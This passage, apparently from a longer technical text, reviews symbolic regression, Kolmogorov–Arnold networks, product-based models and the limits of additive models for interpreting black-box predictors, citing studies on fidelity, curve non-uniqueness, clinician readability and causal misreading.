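AI Feynman also looks for new coordinates. If adding the same constant to two inputs leaves the output unchanged, only their difference matters, so one input can replace the two. Newton's law of gravitation has nine inputs, including the positions of two bodies. The program reduced these to six by analyzing their units, used the network to find that two pairs mattered only through their differences, and then split the remaining function into two factors. It found all 100 of its test equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while earlier software found 71.

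Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, added a test for functions that are additive only on an unknown scale. If f = F(g(x₁) + h(x₂)), the slope of F multiplies both slopes of f, so it cancels in their ratio:

s(x₁, x₂) = (∂f/∂x₁) / (∂f/∂x₂) = g′(x₁) / h′(x₂).

The method therefore checks whether s is a function of x₁ times a function of x₂. For √(x₁² + x₂²), s is x₁/x₂, which passes. For x₂(x₁ + x₂), s is x₂/(x₁ + 2x₂), which fails.

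This test handles two inputs. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) uses a related test for any number of inputs. For each pair, it divides the mixed second derivative by the product of the two first derivatives. If f = F(g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …), the result is F″/F′² for every pair. The test can show that a scale T removes the interactions and can also identify T, which must satisfy −T″(f)/T′(f) = F″/F′². For a product of positive inputs, the right-hand side is 1/f, and the logarithm satisfies the equation.

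### Why small errors spoil the tests

Suppose the true function is x₁ + x₂, and a network has learned it plus a small ripple, 0.001 · sin(10x₁) · sin(10x₂). The network's output is never wrong by more than 0.001. Its slopes are wrong by up to 0.01, and its mixed second derivative, which should be zero, reaches 0.1. Each differentiation multiplies the maximum error by 10 because the ripple has an angular frequency of 10 in each input.

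Real networks behave similarly. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks*, compared errors in values, slopes and second derivatives for 360 fits to physics equations. In 356 of them, the slope error was within a factor of two of the geometric mean of the other two errors, as it would be for a ripple of one wavelength. In their paper on symbolic regression, they say that testing whether a mixed derivative is zero becomes unreliable when second derivatives have errors of about 10%, causing the search to miss real splits and accept false ones.

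NestyNet reduces these errors by changing both the model and the training method. The model is a sum of smooth hinges of the form log(1 + e^z), where z is a weighted sum of the inputs, and its derivatives have explicit formulas. Training uses the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which accounts for how the parameters' effects overlap. Most of the benefit may come from training. When Ibata and colleagues fitted the same 960-parameter model to a difficult equation, the squared error was 3.38 with Adam, the usual method for neural networks, 0.0105 with the quasi-Newton method L-BFGS, and 0.0000023 with their Levenberg–Marquardt training.

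Across the benchmark, NestyNet's mixed derivatives were typically about 1,400 times as accurate as those of a standard network trained with Adam, and about 400 times as accurate as those of the same network after refinement with L-BFGS. However, the standard network was small, with two layers of 64 units. On one equation with three inputs, a Gaussian process did as well as NestyNet, and both had errors of 0.03% to 0.04% in the values and just over 1% in the second derivatives. The Gaussian process becomes impractical for large samples because 100,000 points would require a matrix of about 80 GB.

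With these derivatives, Ibata and colleagues recovered all 120 equations of an extended AI Feynman benchmark exactly, using 2,000 noiseless training points per equation and the units of every quantity. With 10% noise in the output, they recovered between 54 and 62, depending on how the program chose among candidate formulas. The computation needed to try every split grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Physics equations also suit the method unusually well, because many of them consist of sums, products and distances.

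Accurate derivatives matter most for finding the law behind the data. For an analyst describing an existing black box, a ripple in the black box is a real interaction, even if it is too small to matter. The four-point test on well-separated points is safer for this purpose. In the ripple example, its result is at most 0.004, whereas the mixed derivative reaches 0.1.

### Sums of curves of sums

Ten-bit parity has no additive part on any increasing scale, but it is easy to write as an outer function of an inner sum. The inner sum is the total of the bits, and the outer function is a zigzag curve that is 0 at even totals and 1 at odd ones.

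In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov proved that every continuous function on a box can be built from such pieces. For d inputs, the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem states that

f(x₁, …, x_d) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) ),

where q runs from 1 to 2d + 1 and p from 1 to d. With ten inputs there are 21 outer functions Φ_q and 210 inner functions φ_qp, each of a single variable.

Every continuous function can be written in the theorem's form, so we learn nothing more about a continuous black box from knowing that it has this form. An additive model is more restrictive because it has only the formula's inner sum. Most functions can't be written that way, so passing the four-point test is informative.

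The proof also shows why the curves can be unreadable. For two inputs, it divides the square into small blocks and chooses inner functions that are nearly constant along the sides of each block. Their sum gives each block its own number, and the outer function maps that number to the value of f in the block. Five overlapping grids cover the gaps between blocks, and the proof repeats the construction with finer and finer grids. The inner functions can be the same for every f, so their curves contain no information about the particular model. Two neighbouring numbers may belong to distant blocks, so the outer curves can be jagged even if f is smooth. Vitushkin showed in 1954 that the theorem fails if all the functions must be continuously differentiable, so smoother pieces are not always available.

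Some functions can still have short, smooth decompositions. For example, the product x₁x₂ needs two outer parabolas, one applied to x₁ + x₂ and the other to x₁ − x₂.

Ziming Liu and colleagues proposed *Kolmogorov–Arnold networks* (KANs) in 2024 to learn such versions. An ordinary network multiplies each value by a weight and applies a fixed curve at each unit. A KAN puts a separate adjustable curve, usually a spline, on every connection and only adds at the units. With one layer, it is an additive model. With two layers and two middle units, it can represent x₁x₂ with four straight lines and two parabolas, which a person can check by eye. A two-layer KAN as wide as the theorem requires for ten inputs has 231 curves and 21 unnamed middle quantities.

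The theorem does not guarantee that KANs are accurate, because their splines are smooth and the functions in the theorem need not be. Liu and colleagues aimed to outperform ordinary networks on small scientific problems, and other researchers have since used KANs for differential equations, molecules and sensor data. The adjustable curves can require many parameters and a lot of computation. Success on small formulas is also weak evidence about large models, because those formulas have a short form and the functions that large models learn may not.

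### Formulas that describe a black box

A *symbolic metamodel* is a surrogate in the form of an explicit formula. *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2019) builds one from Meijer G-functions, a family of functions with adjustable parameters. Particular parameter values give exponentials, logarithms and many other familiar functions, so gradient descent on the parameters can move between them.

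*Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili, 2023) simplifies the Kolmogorov–Arnold formula by keeping only one outer function, which leaves its input unchanged, and adding the product of every pair of inputs as a new input. The result is an additive model in the original inputs and their pairwise products, so ten inputs become 55. It can't represent x₁x₂x₃. Most parameter settings also give functions that have no familiar formula, so the result may be hard to read even when it fits.

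Abroshan and colleagues keep several outer functions and restrict every curve to one of five types: a cubic polynomial, an exponential, a sine, a logarithm or a simple fraction. A genetic algorithm selects which inputs go into each sum and the type of each curve, and gradient descent adjusts the curves' parameters. For a neural network that predicts the resistance of yachts, the resulting formula reproduced 99.3% of the variance in the network's output.

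The method had the lowest error on three of four known test functions. For e^(−3x₀ + x₁), it reached an R² of 0.996, compared with 0.27 for the earlier metamodel, and returned

0.854 · exp(−2.438 sin(1.371x₀ − 0.0318) + 0.684x₁ / (0.016x₁² + 0.204x₁ + 0.426)).

Abroshan and colleagues point out that the outer exponential is correct. The inner functions are wrong, because both should be straight lines. The sine roughly follows −3x₀ when x₀ is between 0 and 1, but at x₀ = 2 it contributes −1.0, while the true term is −6. Someone who took the formula literally would conclude that x₀ has a periodic effect. A formula can thus suggest a mechanism that is in neither the black box nor the data, a risk that a plain curve over the observed range avoids.

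They also criticise symbolic pursuit, a 2020 method that adds up functions of weighted sums, because they say that such a formula can't represent x₁x₂. It can, because x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4. But the number of terms grows quickly with the number of inputs, and the corresponding identity needs four terms for a product of three inputs and 512 for a product of ten.

### Products instead of sums

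Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, propose using products directly. They call a function *separable* if it is a product of one-input functions, and build models from sums and differences of such products.

Their case against additive explanation uses the function x₁²x₂(1 + x₃), where the inputs are independent and x₃ has a mean of −1. The factor 1 + x₃ averages to zero, so the partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat even though x₁ has a strong effect in almost every case. They also raise the familiar problems of cancellation in Shapley values and extrapolation in partial dependence.

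These problems arise when an explanation drops the interactions. The full functional ANOVA reproduces this function exactly with four components. Because the function is separable, it can also be described more briefly as a single product, and the difference in length grows with the number of factors.

Liu and Hiabu also argue that partial dependence works properly for a product, because averaging over the other inputs only multiplies each factor by a constant. In their own example that constant is zero. Their method, *Tensor Separation Learning* (TSL), avoids this by requiring every factor to be positive and representing negative values through subtraction. Each stage of the model is

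λ₊ · m₊₁(x₁) · … · m₊ₚ(xₚ) − λ₋ · m₋₁(x₁) · … · m₋ₚ(xₚ).

TSL fits each stage to the errors of the earlier ones. It divides the range of one input at a time, as a decision tree does, and adjusts both products on each side of the cut. It repeats this on resampled data, discards results that differ too much from a typical one, and averages the rest. After each stage, it recalculates the weights λ of all the stages.

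To make the model easier to interpret, Liu and Hiabu combine the two factors of each input into a *backbone*, √(m₊m₋), and a *tilt*, ½ log(m₊/m₋). With the weights included, the product of the backbones is the stage's strength b, and the sum of the tilts is its direction d. The stage's output is 2b · sinh(d). For example, if the weighted products of the m₊ and m₋ factors are 8 and 2, b is 4, d is 0.69 and the output is 6. For the function x₁²x₂(1 + x₃), the backbone for x₁ shows the quadratic effect that partial dependence misses.

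The backbone is available only because TSL stores its two products separately. Partial dependence of the whole TSL model is as flat as for any other model. TSL is therefore a new kind of predictive model, and it can explain an existing black box only if the analyst trains it on the black box's outputs.

Liu and Hiabu compared prediction errors on 27 regression datasets. The table gives the root mean squared error on held-out data for four of them. Beylkin and colleagues published the older separable model in 2009, and the EBM includes pair terms.

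| Dataset | EBM | Older model, up to 2 products | Older model, up to 10 products | TSL, up to 10 stages | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social mobility | 20.2 | 7.7 | 22.9 | 9.5 | 17.7 |
| Auction verification | 1,738 | 997 | 682 | 624 | 369 |
| California house prices | 48,866 | 195,728 | 62,162 | 49,376 | 44,971 |
| Fish toxicity | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.98 |

Among the interpretable models, TSL was best on five of the 27 datasets, the EBM on five and the older separable model on 13. These results are stronger evidence for using products than for TSL itself. Each result comes from a single split of the data, so small differences mean little. Liu and Hiabu say they compared TSL with the older model at matched budgets on California house prices, where TSL did better, but ten stages can contain 20 products, so the budgets may not have been equal.

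TSL more than halved the EBM's error on the social mobility dataset. But that dataset's structure is already known to be additive in logarithms, so a GAM with a log link might do equally well there.

Separable curves are also ambiguous. If the data occupy only the lower-left and upper-right quarters of a square, one factor can be doubled and the other halved in one quarter without changing any prediction on the data. Liu and Hiabu found that refitting the same stage on resampled data could give two distinct sets of curves, and they warn that the factors are generally not unique. A single stage can also be misleading on its own. In their California model, the first stage multiplies a peak at the longitude of Los Angeles by a peak at the latitude of the San Francisco Bay Area, so it predicts high prices in the inland desert, which the second stage subtracts.

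### Are the new variables readable?

Rotations, inner sums and hidden units are all open to the objection that a decomposition in constructed variables is only as readable as those variables. In the extreme case, the analyst can choose the black box's output as a new coordinate. Any function is then additive, with a straight line as its only curve, but the reader learns nothing about how the output depends on the original inputs.

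Writing the product x₁x₂ in terms of the sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂ has a milder form of the same drawback. If x₂ is 3 and x₁ rises from 1 to 2, the sum goes from 4 to 5, which adds 2.25 to the product, and the difference goes from −2 to −1, which adds 0.75. The total change of 3 is correct, but finding it takes two curves and the value of x₂, so the interaction remains for a reader who thinks in the original inputs.

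Changing the scale avoids this drawback, because one curve still shows the effect of one input. In the second price table, a house of 140 m² costs 7/3 as much as one of 60 m² at every distance.

New coordinates are useful when they have a meaning independent of the function. Units give a first check. The sum of a floor area and a price per square metre has no unit, so the identity for x₁x₂ doesn't help interpret that price table. By contrast, the difference between two positions is a distance. Ibata and colleagues' program can be set to reject any sum of quantities with different units.

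A second check is whether the new variable improves predictions for new cases. Ibata and colleagues tried this on the rotation of 48 galaxies. They looked for a weighted sum of the accelerations due to gas and to stars that determines the observed acceleration, and found a weight of 0.56 for the stars, close to the roughly 0.5 that astronomers expect on other grounds. On 14 held-out galaxies, a function of this sum alone had a typical error of about 35%, while an unrestricted function of both accelerations was typically wrong by a factor of 4.5. The data were too noisy for the derivative tests to confirm the variable, so the evidence for it comes from the predictions.

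Variables like this are rare in medical and commercial tables. A rotation that mixes age, blood pressure and heart rate produces a quantity doctors have no name for, and an expert could not correct its curve as Caruana and colleagues proposed doing for asthma.

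## Whether an additive form makes a model understood

Additive models have a reputation for being understandable because anyone can look at all of their curves. That reputation depends on five claims, and each of them can fail while the other four hold:

1. The curves are the model's computation.
2. The data determine the curves.
3. People can read the curves.
4. The inputs mean something to the reader.
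5. A curve gives the effect of changing its input.

### The curves as the computation

If the model is itself additive, its constant, curves and link function make up the whole calculation. The curves of a surrogate describe the black box only as closely as the surrogate matches it. In the study of streams, for example, the curves did not account for about 9% of the variance in the forest's predictions, and the errors may be largest in the cases that people dispute.

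In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would compute the same thing, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation is wrong for some cases, and a person can't tell from the explanation alone whether their case is one of them. Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, agrees for tabular data, but not for images or natural language.

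For tabular data, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared nine ways of fitting an additive model with two unrestricted methods on ten classification datasets. The average AUC was 86.6% for the best additive models, 86.6% for boosted trees with three levels and 85.5% for random forests. An exception was predicting deaths in intensive care from the MIMIC-II database, where the random forest reached 86.0% and the best additive model 83.5%.

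Rudin's advice is for people who can choose the model. An auditor often has to examine a model that somebody else built, such as the COMPAS risk score. A readable replacement for COMPAS would not show how COMPAS scored past defendants. An auditor can use a surrogate to find possible patterns to look for and, with query access to the model, test each one, as Tan and colleagues did with their credit network. An auditor who is given only a table of past scores can't run such tests, and Rudin's objection then applies in full.

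### Equal accuracy, different curves

Two analysts can fit additive models to the same data, reach the same accuracy and get different curves. Chang and colleagues compared the EBM, ordinary boosted trees limited to one split each, splines, and FLAM, which penalises differences between neighbouring values of a curve. The average AUCs of these four methods were within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

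Their curves could still contradict each other. On records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, a variant of the EBM estimated no effect of race on the risk of reoffending, while the spline model estimated a strong one. FLAM's curve for length of stay was flat, while the spline's rose steeply. The three models had AUCs of 74.5%, 74.3% and 74.2%, and each varied by about 1.5 points between runs, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one.

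The EBM variant's flat curve for race comes from how it chooses inputs. The standard EBM visits every input in turn, but this variant always adds the next tree to whichever input reduces the error most. The model can therefore capture race's effect through correlated inputs before it uses race, so a flat curve for race doesn't show that the model treats racial groups alike. The variant also predicted less well for some small groups. On census income data, its loss was 5% higher than the standard EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race the census recorded as "Other".

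To compare how closely different methods recover the true curves, Chang and colleagues took the inputs of six real datasets and generated new labels from known additive models of five kinds. Methods tended to recover the curves best when a model of their own kind had generated the labels. The group recommends tree-based models overall, which one of its members, Caruana, helped develop. But when they scored each method by its worst result across the five kinds, from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best, FLAM averaged 54, boosted trees 52, the EBM 38 and splines 35. No method is safe in every case for an analyst who doesn't know what the true curves look like.

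The choice of inputs can be just as arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues fitted neural additive models to simulated data in which the outcome depends directly on x₁, x₅ and x₆, and x₅ is almost exactly the square of x₃. The typical error was 0.528 with the correct three inputs and 0.539 with x₃ in place of x₅; noise alone would give 0.5. The first model's charts show an effect of x₅, while the second's show an effect of x₃ instead. This is an example of concurvity, and with real data there is no known formula to check the charts against.

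Zhang and colleagues urge restraint in describing additive models as interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses. They suggest a single model may be enough for automating decisions, where people mainly need it to behave predictably. For learning about the data, they recommend showing experts several models that predict about equally well, a collection known as a *Rashomon set*.

*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) lets users search this set for a curve they prefer. In a model of diabetes, the curve for blood pressure jumped at about 60. When a user asked for a curve that only falls, the program found one that predicted equally well. Two other requests were for particular ways of removing the jump, but no model in the set met them, and the closest models kept a small step. The search therefore helps users tell which features of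 a curve are needed to fit the data and which came from the fitting method.

Once somebody has chosen a model, its curves are still fixed except for vertical shifts, so an auditor can read from them how that model behaves without asking whether another model would have done as well.

### Can people read the curves?

*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test with doctors. Twelve doctors at a German university hospital watched a ten-minute video and then examined four curves and four heat maps from a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They read individual values correctly 91% of the time. They also judged whether statements about each chart were true, such as that a respiratory rate of around 20 carries the lowest risk, and got 83% right. Guessing would give 50%,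 so if they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer about two thirds of the time. Their median confidence was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels.

The doctors could mostly read the charts, but when they then decided which ones the model should keep, their agreement was almost no better than chance (0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some kept only charts that matched their medical knowledge, while others kept more and planned to treat the model's output with caution.

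Complicated curves take more effort to read. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people to rate the mental effort that 144 curves required. The number of peaks and troughs in a curve explained 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings. The study excluded another 26 people who did not correctly answer all five questions in a test on reading line graphs, so the general public would probably find the curves harder. The ratings measured how hard the curves felt to read, not whether people read them correctly.

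A further difficulty with models of yes-or-no outcomes is that their curves are in log-odds. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which raising an input by one unit adds 1.61 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 5. Alice's risk is 10% and Bob's is 25%, and the model labels anyone at 50% or more as high-risk. The one-unit increase raises Alice's risk to 36% and Bob's to 63%, so only Bob becomes high-risk. Both received the same explanation, and neither could have worked out the result without converting probabilities to odds and back.

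In a study with 36 skilled participants, Dervovic and colleagues found that people could not reliably work out what small logistic models would do, even when they could see all the weights. They did much better after the researchers replaced the S-shaped inverse link with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. A given change in an input then adds the same amount, such as 31 percentage points, to everybody's predicted probability, unless the result reaches 0 or 1. This works for curves as well as weights and needs no retraining, but it changes the model's predictions and makes its probabilities slightly less accurate.

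Pair terms make a model still harder to read, even for specialists. In the study of bicycle-hire charts from *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, the 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert answered 65% of the questions correctly with conditional curves and 31% with heat maps. In a user study by Tan and colleagues, machine learning practitioners used additive explanations more effectively than explanations with interactions, although those with interactions tend to be more faithful to the black box.

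The twelve doctors examined only eight charts, but a full model can have hundreds. The charts came from a model with 34 inputs, which Hegselmann and colleagues had reduced from 714 so that people could review it. A model with all 714 inputs would have had 714 curves and about 254,500 possible heat maps. The larger model was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.872 compared with 0.850 for the smaller one.

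Some of the same researchers later reviewed an entire model. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) started with 1,423 inputs and used an algorithm to reduce the model to 80 curves and five heat maps. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then reviewed all 85 charts in four hours, about three minutes per chart. At that speed, reviewing one curve for each original input would have taken about 67 hours.

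The review found a serious fault that nobody had noticed. In 2019 the hospital had changed how it measured blood clotting time, so five curves learned from older data no longer applied. The team removed those five and 13 other charts, including every heat map. The remaining 67 curves predicted about as well as a black-box model that used all 1,423 inputs.

But the team also reported that they tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence. When a curve was hard to interpret, they were more inclined to trust the algorithm and found it harder to justify removing the curve. So reviewers are most likely to leave faults in the curves they understand least.

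One remedy is to use fewer, simpler charts. *BAM* argues that people can't check the irregular surfaces of ordinary pair terms against what they know, so it builds models from a small number of elliptical hills and valleys. On bicycle rentals, a model with 15 of these had a typical error of 66, compared with 100 for an EBM with curves only and 49 for an EBM with pair terms.

### Inputs without a meaning of their own

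A doctor can compare a curve for age with medical knowledge about age because "age 70" means the same thing for every patient. Many inputs, even in medical tables, don't have such a consistent meaning. The physicians who reviewed the readmission model rejected a curve for the spread of a patient's carbon dioxide pressure over the last day. They could read the chart but couldn't say what it meant for a patient.

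Inputs can also overlap in meaning. The model from the 2020 study had separate curves for a patient's total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, and for its component scores. A patient who opens their eyes more readily scores higher on both one component and the total, so a reader can't interpret either curve by itself.

A pixel is a more extreme case. If a handwritten 7 moves slightly to the right, a person still sees the same 7, but many pixels change. In a collection of centred digits, a pixel has a rough meaning, such as "where the bar of a 7 usually is", and the effects of all 784 pixels can form a picture that a person recognises. In photographs, the same pixel may show a wing in one image and the sky in the next. A curve for its brightness averages over both, so even a perfectly accurate curve would give readers nothing to compare with what they know about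 birds.

Tokens are somewhat better because words have meanings, but those meanings depend on context. "Fine" is praise in "a fine performance" and a punishment in "a parking fine". If a model gives the token the same weight everywhere, that weight is an average over its uses.

For image and language models, an additive decomposition is only useful if someone first finds inputs with a stable meaning. Boix-Adsera and Tessler did this by varying the contents of fixed slots in a prompt. A person can name what each slot changes, so its main effect is easy to understand, but that effect applies only to that prompt. For images, patches could replace pixels as inputs, but in Enouen and Liu's test a sum over small patches recognised only about half as many birds as the full network.

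Another option is to train a network to extract quantities that people can name, such as the length of a bird's beak, and then add up a curve for each. The curves show how beak length affects the answer, but people still can't read the network that measures the beak.

### Changing the output and changing the world

In an additive model, the curve for an input shows exactly how the model's output changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. This can be completely different from the effect of changing that input in real life.

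Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points per tablet, every 10 points of blood pressure add 0.2 to the log-odds of a stroke, and the drug has no other effect. An additive model with both inputs should learn a rising curve for blood pressure and a flat one for tablets, because the number of tablets adds no information beyond blood pressure. The flat curve describes the model correctly, but taking another tablet lowers a patient's blood pressure and therefore reduces the true log-odds of a stroke by 0.2.

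Zapata Gonzalez describes the general form of this error, in which an analyst changes one input while holding fixed another that it influences, a situation that would not arise. The paper proposes drawing a graph of which variables cause which, and fitting a separate readable model for each variable that has causes in the graph. To find a tablet's effect on the risk of a stroke, an analyst uses one model to predict the new blood pressure and a second to calculate the risk from that prediction. The causal information comes from the graph, not from the curves, and Zapata Gonzalez concedes that in practice nobody can confirm that a graph is exactly right.

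The opposite problem occurs when a cause is missing from the inputs. The pneumonia model had no input for treatment, so asthma itself appeared protective.

Even an explanation for a curve's strange shape needs separate evidence. In the intensive care data, Chang and colleagues found that the EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. They attribute the dips to doctors using these values as thresholds and treating patients just above them more aggressively. The dips don't show that raising a patient's blood pressure from 174 to 176 would make them safer.

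The treatment explanation is plausible, but another experiment in the same paper weakens it. When Chang and colleagues generated labels from a smooth curve for blood pressure, the tree-based models still learned a drop at 175 and an abrupt jump at 225, so the fitting method can produce at least part of the pattern. Records of who received which treatment would be much better evidence than the shape of the curve.

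*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* uses the same kind of model to study such thresholds, and justifies the choice partly by stating that the model's curves can take any shape "without any implicit preferences". The experiment with smooth labels contradicts this. The study also refits its models on resampled data to obtain confidence intervals, which help separate real features from sampling noise, but refitting can't remove a bias toward jumps that all the refitted models share.

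Sometimes, however, a person wants to change the model's output itself. A loan applicant may only need a score above the bank's threshold, and the curves show which changes would raise it. But one action can change several inputs, and the applicant has to consider them all. Closing a credit card, for example, can change the number of accounts, their average age and the share of available credit in use. Raising the score also doesn't make the applicant more likely to repay.

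### What each kind of understanding requires

People want to understand models for different purposes, and few of these purposes require all five claims. The table separates four purposes: working out the model's output for a case, auditing how it responds to its inputs, correcting it, and learning about causes in the world.

| Claim | Working out the output | Audit | Correction | Causal knowledge |
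|---|---|---|---|---|
| The curves are the computation | Yes, or high fidelity | Yes, or tests by query | Yes | No |
| The data determine the curves | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| People can read the curves | Only if done by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The inputs mean something | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A curve gives the effect of a change in the world | No | No | Often | Yes |

Correcting a model by editing its curves works only if the model itself is additive, because editing a surrogate's curve doesn't change the black box. It also depends partly on whether the data determine the curves. If a hospital deletes one curve, correlated inputs may still produce the same effect, as the inputs related to race did in the Florida data. The person editing a curve also often needs to know what causes its shape. The doctors could correct the asthma curve only because they knew about the treatment.

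An audit doesn't need unique curves because it concerns one particular model. But an auditor who wants to know whether the model's results differ between racial groups can't rely on the curve for race, and should directly compare the model's outputs and errors for each group.

Causal knowledge is the most demanding. The curves must match causal effects in the world, whether or not they match a particular model's computation. Checking this takes an experiment or a causal graph that experts are prepared to defend, and an additive model fitted to observational data provides neither.
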